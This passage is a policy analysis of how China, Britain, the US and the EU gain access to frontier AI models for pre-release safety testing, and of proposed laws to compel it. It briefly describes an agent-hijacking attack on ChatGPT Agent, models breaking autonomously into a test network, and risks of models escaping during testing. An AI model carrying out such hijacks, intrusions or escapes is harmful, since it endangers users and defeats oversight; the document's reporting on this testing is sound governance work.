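TC260 is the most obvious place to connect the two sides. It already manages the standard used in filing, and Zhou's group includes people who know how to test for severe risks, so TC260 could add such tests. Some Chinese scholars have proposed going further. Two legal scholars at Tongji University want a permanent center that brings together industry, safety experts and regulators to assess the risks of open-weight models. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants a future AI law to require developers to monitor and prevent catastrophic risks throughout a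 model's life. That duty would no longer depend on a company choosing to register for a test.

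## How much access do British, American and European testers get?

Britain and the United States have nearly the reverse of China's problem. Their institutes employ expert testers, but these testers see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing. CAISI has more experience of evaluating advanced models than any other part of the US government, but it can't license a model or control its release.

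Western oversight of AI models is also partly compulsory. The European Union has a legal right to demand access to a model. In 2026 the US government temporarily kept American models from foreign users, although no federal law requires a safety test.

### From a summit pledge to an executive order

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments could test their new models before release. Britain set up its institute the same month. There was no penalty for breaking the pledge, and by the following spring the institute had failed to get access to some developers' models before launch. A committee of MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee also wanted ministers to be ready to legislate if regulators lacked powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be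 prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

The American institute signed formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since made similar arrangements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the evaluations focus on hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Separately, the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has examined Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024, according to Asia Society.

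The British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI that June. The new names reflected more emphasis on national security, but neither institute gained the power to demand access to a model.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that added a second American process. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave security agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials.

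The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the government can get a model much more than 30 days before the public does. But only hacking ability can make a model "covered", so one that was unusually helpful with pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the process. CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements.

A May draft allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The signed order also explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

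### What testers receive

Early access is of little use if it comes the day before launch. The British and American institutes said they had a limited period for their first joint test, of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024. The 2026 order does include a suggested period, but 30 days is the maximum and a developer can offer less.

Which version of a model testers get matters as much as when they get it. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported in September 2025 that they had given the two institutes models with protections removed, prototypes of new safeguards, and internal information about how the safeguards worked. OpenAI also let British testers read the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for biological misuse. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

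With this kind of help, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. Its testers combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let someone take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

Some of the models that OpenAI supplied were "helpful-only", meaning the developer had not trained them to refuse. Chinese officials get an account without the added moderation layer, but the published procedure does not give them a model without its trained refusals. A model with its refusals intact is the right one for checking political answers, since officials want to know what it will decline to say. A tester checking whether a model could attack a company needs the helpful-only version, because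 a refusal would hide the ability.

These are the companies' own accounts of cooperation that went well. The testing agreements have mostly stayed private, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer is allowed to delay or edit a report about its model.

Governments also restrict what the public learns. The hacking benchmark under the June order is classified, and the order provides for nondisclosure terms. According to Asia Society, officials reportedly told CAISI that month to stop publishing model evaluations while agencies implemented the order. CAISI has since published findings on Chinese models, so the pause was either short or limited to American models.

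### From a weak network to a hardened one

Britain's AI Security Institute says it studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years. Its hacking tests are the clearest public evidence of what it can do when developers cooperate.

One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. In the spring of 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to the AI Security Institute. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete the attack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defenses, and that the institute saw the skill as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

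On December 1, 2026, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which gives results from its hardest network. Its staff had hardened the network and not planted any way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, and both did original security research to do so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

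The conditions favored the attacker, because nobody was defending the network and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The results therefore don't show that either model could break into a well-guarded company from outside. They are still evidence of very rapid progress, since no model had beaten the institute's small and weakly defended network before April.

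The safeguards were also off, which required OpenAI's cooperation. With them on, the institute might have measured mainly how often the models refused requests. OpenAI had already given both models its "Critical" rating for hacking risk, and the institute said its results supported that rating. Such an outside check is useful to customers and governments, who would otherwise have to rely on the company's own assessment. But the institute needed OpenAI's permission to run the test and had no power to act on the result.

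### Seventeen days in the autumn

In September 2026 the British institute lost early access to American models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 that month without giving it to the institute, and said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until the US government had examined them. A British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

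The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted American systems secured first. One senior US official put it more bluntly, giving the reason as "Because they're American companies", and said this was the policy for every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the institute usually tests models before release. If the official is right, the policy had not previously prevented this. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report.

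Washington then reversed course. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. That matches the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption was probably longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had withheld before the first report.

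Seventeen days is a long time when developers launch three models in one day. Once a model is on general sale, the institute can use it as a customer, but customers don't get a version without safeguards or time to report a flaw before launch. The institute could not use Mythos 5.1 even as a customer.

Neither company is known to have wanted to shut the British testers out. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access quickly. The episode shows that an agreement between a developer and a foreign institute also depends on the developer's own government, which could end the arrangement with a request even though it had not signed the agreement.

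### What the Commons committee found missing

Five weeks after access returned, a House of Commons committee concluded that Britain should not have to rely on goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's work but points out that it is not a regulator and that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The committee lists ten gaps, and most of them concern powers that an examiner would need before or during a launch:

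- **Access.** No statute lets the government require a developer to hand over a model for testing.
- **Evidence before release.** A developer doesn't have to prove that a model is safe before launching it, and nobody independent has to verify what it claims.
- **Stopping a launch.** The government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
- **Use inside the company.** Controls on training, containment and internal use before release are insufficient.
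- **Irreversible release.** Safeguards are too weak for releases that a developer cannot take back, as when it publishes a model's weights.

The committee also wants mandatory incident reports, defined limits on acceptable risk, clearer liability and better protection for whistleblowers.

These gaps depend on one another. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Suppose British testers receive a model three weeks before launch and find it can take over a hardened network. They can tell the company and the minister. The company may postpone the launch, but it would break no AI safety law by going ahead. A right of access alone would not make that launch illegal.

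British legislation would also have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese firms develop most of the strongest models, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then launch elsewhere first.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri agree that only legislation could secure access, but they want the institute to rely less on that access. They credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but argue that it could also set requirements for private testing firms, maintain the evaluation software that other institutes use, and research verification. This is a sensible precaution against a repeat of September, but it doesn't replace early testing, because private firms also need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

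The gap on internal use became more pressing within two weeks. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs part of a letter from the institute, reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In it, the institute warns that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. An examination at launch would come too late to affect this use.

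### How Washington controls releases without a testing law

No federal law requires American developers to submit their models for safety testing. But according to Asia Society, the government used export control law in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, because it feared that foreign adversaries could get around the model's safeguards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days that month, apparently through the same order.

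CNBC reported that in July the administration went further by dictating which organizations could use the newest models, a choice OpenAI and Anthropic had previously made themselves. It had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that the government does not approve AI releases.

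The disagreement resembles the one over Chinese model filing, which is not formally a license. In both countries, officials can influence a launch even though no statute requires their approval, and a company has good reason to agree to their requests because the government can hurt it in other ways. After June, an American developer could hardly treat a White House request as optional.

But China still routinely reviews even harmless services, while Washington has intervened only occasionally and over a handful of very capable models. Washington's interventions have also been hard to predict, as the reversal in October showed. A British tester or a foreign customer can't look up when access will end or what would restore it, because there is no published procedure.

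The institutions are also unsettled. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. In June a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The administration says some reporting is now compulsory. Its AI task force announced on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

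According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California's SB 53 requires leading developers to disclose how they manage severe risks and has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest powers in the West to compel access to AI models. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and are often built into other firms' products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that offer these models in the EU, wherever they are based.

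The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

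Several articles give the Commission ways to check:

- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.
- Under Article 93 it can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
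- Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is one of the grounds.

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion, far more than the Chinese fine for failing to file an algorithm.

The European Commission can order an evaluation only to check compliance after a provider's documents have proved insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Providers don't need the AI Office's approval to launch a model. Those that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised to send the office a report on a model's risks before putting it on the market, but they don't have to wait for an answer. The Act mostly doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally, and China's Article 17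 doesn't apply to them either.

The duties on providers began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on August 2, 2026. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a compelled evaluation, a recall or a fine under these powers, though it may have requested documents privately. The British institute has published far more results, although it lacks the EU's right to compel evaluations.

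### Proposals in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley said he would "go farther" than the June order and make reporting and monitoring mandatory, according to King & Spalding. A bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a Department of Energy program to evaluate advanced systems.

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws.

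| Proposal | Main backer or status | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies; lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

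The MONITOR Act comes closest to Chinese model filing, since a developer would need approval before release, but it would cover only advanced models.

The draft SAFE AI Act would let evaluators inside a company see a model while its developers were still training it, which neither model filing nor a check at launch allows. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the summer of 2028.

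## What does a power to compel access add, and what does it risk?

The table compares China's model filing with the testing that British and American institutes do by agreement.

| Point | Chinese model filing | British and American testing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 17 of the Interim Measures, extended by the CAC's practice | Agreements with developers; a voluntary process under the June 2026 US order |
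| Timing | Before public launch, with no deadline for officials | Usually before launch, for as long as the developer allows |
| Depth of access | Prompts, with and without the added moderation layer | Sometimes models without safeguards, plus internal information |
| Risks tested | 31 risks, mostly in content and user protection | Mainly hacking and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons |
| Expertise | Little known; some tests reportedly outsourced | Specialist testers |
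| Publication | Accepted filings, without test results | Some detailed reports; agreements mostly private |
| Power to stop a launch | Yes, by withholding acceptance | None for the institutes, though Washington has used other powers |

The two systems differ on every point, so the table can't show which differences come from compulsion. For example, Chinese officials chose the narrow list of risks they test for, and they could choose a different one.

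### Could China keep the review and change the tests?

The CAC could use its power over launches to block a model that is too good at hacking, and revising a standard would be enough to add tests for this. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) propose making acceptance of a filing depend partly on tests for dangerous capabilities.

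CAICT found that Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks use overlapping methods, according to AI Safety in China. But foreign evaluators pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

It is less clear who would run the new tests. Beijing still has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier AI risks, according to Asia Society, and the CAC was already struggling with the number of filings in 2024. If a serious examination for dangerous capabilities takes five specialists two weeks, examining all 133 models accepted in September and October 2026 would have required about 150 specialists working full time for those two months. Examining only the five most capable models would have required about six specialists.

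In spring 2024 the CAC relaxed its security assessments for data exports, partly because it couldn't keep up with applications, as Bit Wise points out. To reduce its AI workload in a similar way, it would need to pick out the most capable models. Article 17 doesn't provide a way to do that because it depends on a model's audience. A threshold for training computation, like the EU's, would be rough but workable. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* describes a draft TC260 standard that grades AI applications by risk. But an application's grade is a poor guide to the underlying model, since the same model can power both a harmless repair assistant and a hacking tool.

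The government could solve the problems of expertise and backlog with money, but its wish to spread AI quickly may be the bigger obstacle. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), Wang also promised transition periods and guidance to reduce companies' compliance burden, and supervised "sandboxes" where companies can try out products with more room for mistakes.

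The government also has conflicting interests. Angela Huyue Zhang has argued, as Zhang and colleagues note, that it is at once policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator of Chinese AI, and that these roles create tensions. It may hesitate to delay a leading company's best model by several weeks. But it already accepts delays of unknown length to check models' political answers, so it could presumably accept them to check hacking ability if its leaders were worried enough. A capability test for a handful of models therefore looks feasible, and whether it happens depends mostly on political priorities.

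### Do developers share more when they can refuse?

A regulator can order a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily make the company's engineers help with the testing. A model's score on a difficult task depends on the tools, instructions and computing time that testers give it, and its developer usually knows best how to set these up. A company that resents an inspection can provide only what the law requires, and testers may then underestimate what the model can do.

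Willing cooperation can produce results that an order to hand over a model probably would not. In the US, for example, the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency and Anthropic jointly developed classifiers, programs that detect attempts to misuse a model for nuclear purposes. Other developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Asia Society.

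When testing is voluntary, a developer with worrying results has the most reason to delay or refuse access. Developers can also change their promises. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause a model's development if safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. They also report that by December 2025 eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published the promised safety frameworks. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for hacking ability and self-replication but has kept the results private.

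A regulator that can compel access can get deep access and still encourage cooperation. Chinese officials get only test accounts because that is all the CAC asks for, while the European Commission can demand source code. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognized way to show that it meets the AI Act's binding duties, which non-signers have to prove by other means. This makes cooperation the easier choice, and the Commission can still order an evaluation if a company withholds too much.

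Cooperation therefore probably produces better tests, at least with developers that want to be tested. A legal right of access matters most for those that don't, and it could also help testers negotiate with a company that is willing but slow to grant access.

### What would limit a power to block releases?

A government can use the power to keep dangerous models offline to block inconvenient ones too. China's system is partly meant to do this. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* describes the CAC as directly under the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. A democratic government would start with a different purpose, but later officials could use the power against a chatbot that criticized them.

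A draft US bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico revealed in October 2026, is one example of how a law might prevent this. The Chinese business site Huxiu examines it in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026). Anthropic would be subject to the bill, so it has an interest in keeping the government's power narrow, but the draft is still useful because it addresses several limits that China's system lacks.

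Under Anthropic's draft, the US government could seek to stop a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over the model. The risk would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in losses, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft has nothing like China's ban on harming the nation's image, and a president could not plausibly claim that an unwelcome answer about an election meets its criteria.

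The draft may go too far in the other direction. Huxiu points out that no publicly disclosed AI incident would have met the threshold. The word "imminent" is a particular problem because a test can show that a model can attack a power grid, but rarely that somebody is about to use it that way. A legislature could keep the narrow list of harms and require strong evidence that a model can cause one of them, instead of evidence that a disaster is imminent.

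A Chinese company whose filing stalls may have no decision to challenge in court. The Supreme People's Court did issue opinions on AI disputes in September 2026, according to an article by the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng (translated in Cowhig 2026, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*). But Zou's examples are face-swapping and voice cloning, where people need protection from other people and companies. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to order a halt. A judge would need time and technical advice, and the delay could be dangerous if a model were already spreading. A better design might let officials order a short pause immediately and require a judge's approval to extend it.

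Bit Wise found that the CAC's procedure could differ from one company to another, and that the same office could change it within three months. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a company stalled because of a worse model or worse connections. A democratic regulator could publish its reasons and leave out details that would help attackers. This is harder for dangerous capabilities, since the benchmark under the June 2026 US order is classified.

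Independent evaluators under Anthropic's draft would register with the Commerce Department, unlike the unnamed outside testers that the CAC reportedly uses. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Companies could pay them, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator might still be lenient with a company to keep its business, so it would be safer for the government to choose the evaluator and collect the fee.

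The draft would also prevent other federal agencies from stopping an advanced model on their own. That could have mattered in June 2026, when the government restricted an Anthropic model without an AI licensing law. A narrow statute could leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have now, if it also closed off informal ways of restricting models. China's experience is a strong argument against giving officials an undefined power, but it applies much less to a power with these limits.

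### Is a review at launch too late?

A review at launch works well when the danger comes from customers. A criminal who wants a chatbot's help usually has to wait for its release, and officials can easily see when that happens. But a review at launch comes too late to prevent a model from escaping during testing, being stolen, or being used to build its successor.

To cover these cases, examiners need access during training. According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU's code of practice calls for companies to run lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which can depend on training computation, the stage of development or how many people have access. The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI starts earlier and recommends predicting a model's abilities before development begins. Companies would do most of this work themselves, so somebody outside would still need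 the right to check it.

China already requires an ethics review before launch, though few people would think of it as AI testing. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued final measures, summarized by AI Safety in China, that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. The committees must review projects before they go ahead, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that exception.

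These reviews cover the right period, but they're a weak check on dangerous capabilities. A company's own committee can conduct the initial review, and there is no model to test before a project starts. Ethics reviewers may also know little about hacking or biology. CAICT and a state standards institute plan standards on risk assessment and the technical skills reviewers need, which could make the reviews more useful. It would also help to require developers to return to the committee when training produces an unexpected ability, as it did with GLM-5.3.

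Beijing can also restrict internal use when it is worried enough. In March 2026, after the AI agent OpenClaw had spread through Chinese companies and local governments, regulators moved to restrict it in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. The national computer emergency response team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or production data. But state-owned enterprises and agencies already answer to the state, and they had adopted OpenClaw from outside. Telling a private developer how it may use its own unreleased model would be a much bigger step.

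Earlier access also carries risks. Officials inside a laboratory could see its most valuable secrets, and each additional person with access makes theft or leaks more likely. A government could also use what it learned to direct research or favor a competitor, so limits on political misuse matter more the earlier it gains access.

A check at launch still has some value even if the developer has used the model internally for months, because the launch may give millions of people access to it.

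### Chinese proposals for binding rules on frontier risks

The most detailed proposal comes from Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at Chinese, British and American universities. They want every leading Chinese developer to have a frontier safety policy, in which the company specifies in advance:

- which dangerous capabilities it will test for, and how often
- what level of each capability would require action
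- what protections it would then apply, which could include stopping a release

Such a level might resemble one of the red lines in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which a model crosses by making it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents.

Zhang and colleagues connect these policies to China's system for handling disasters. The Emergency Response Law divides that work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the risks to monitor and prevent. In September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines on generative AI emergencies, with ten incident types and four severity levels. Under the proposal, agreed thresholds and regular tests would provide prevention and early warning, much as seismic monitoring does for earthquakes.

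Zhang and colleagues would make two changes to the CAC's filing. A company would have to include its frontier safety policy, with several thresholds above its current model's abilities. The model would also have to pass tests for catastrophic risks, which could be the Shanghai laboratory's evaluations. The tests seem much more valuable than the policy, because companies already produce plenty of paperwork for the filing and could set their own thresholds too high. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the policies work best against dangers people can anticipate and measure, and that companies checking themselves may report too little.

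The proposal is an academic paper presented at a conference in June 2026, and neither the CAC nor TC260 is known to have adopted it. The existing emergency guidelines mention frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. On November 6, 2026, the national legislature amended 15 laws, including the Emergency Response Law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports the vote but does not connect the emergency amendment to AI.

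At least four groups of legal scholars have drafted a general AI law. None of the drafts has legal force.

| Draft | Published | Approach | Bearing on frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | First version in 2023 | Dedicated regulator and licenses for high-risk activities | Strongest; would require developers to monitor and prevent catastrophic risks |
| Group led by Zhang Linghan | By 2024 | Sets out when developers, providers and users are liable | Liability for misuse |
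| Nanjing University | April 2026 | 13-page "basic law", with details left to later rules | Risk tiers based mainly on how people use AI |
| Zhejiang University | October 2026 | Protects users and lightens companies' duties | Focuses on other problems, such as copyright and face-swapping |

The Academy's draft attracted foreign attention early, and DigiChina gathered specialists to discuss it in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). The draft by Zhang Linghan's group, which CSET translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, would allow developers to train on copyrighted material in most cases.

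The Nanjing draft would ban using AI for terrorism or to harm national security. According to AI Safety in China, the draft's high-risk category covers areas such as health care, finance and critical infrastructure, along with systems capable of large-scale "social mobilization". The concern about social mobilization behind Article 17 would therefore carry over into the new law. The draft also gives rights to people affected by AI and restricts the state's own use of it, which could provide some of the limits that the filing system lacks.

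The Zhejiang draft could weaken the review. Scholars told Caixin that it responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch (*浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉*, 2026). A lighter procedure for ordinary products could free officials to examine the strongest models, but only if the law required it.

The government says it wants AI legislation. The national legislature put AI in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, according to Legal 500. At the same press conference on November 3, Wang promised faster work on a fundamental and comprehensive AI law, as Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). But there is still no official draft. In April, state media published two articles arguing that conditions were "not ripe" for a single national law because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

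Zhang Linghan thinks the effort is evolving and has not stalled. According to AI Safety in China, she argued in two newspaper essays that China should adapt its whole legal system to AI, partly by adding provisions to existing laws such as the road traffic law. The Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI fits this approach. Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer quoted in Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025), sees the article as a legal foundation for future safety rules.

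Binding rules on frontier risks therefore seem more likely to come first through a standard or a departmental rule than through a general law. Wang also said that AI developers and operators need to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. If the government made such disclosure a legal duty that covered unreleased models, a developer would have to report a dangerous ability when it appeared in training, before there was any product to file.
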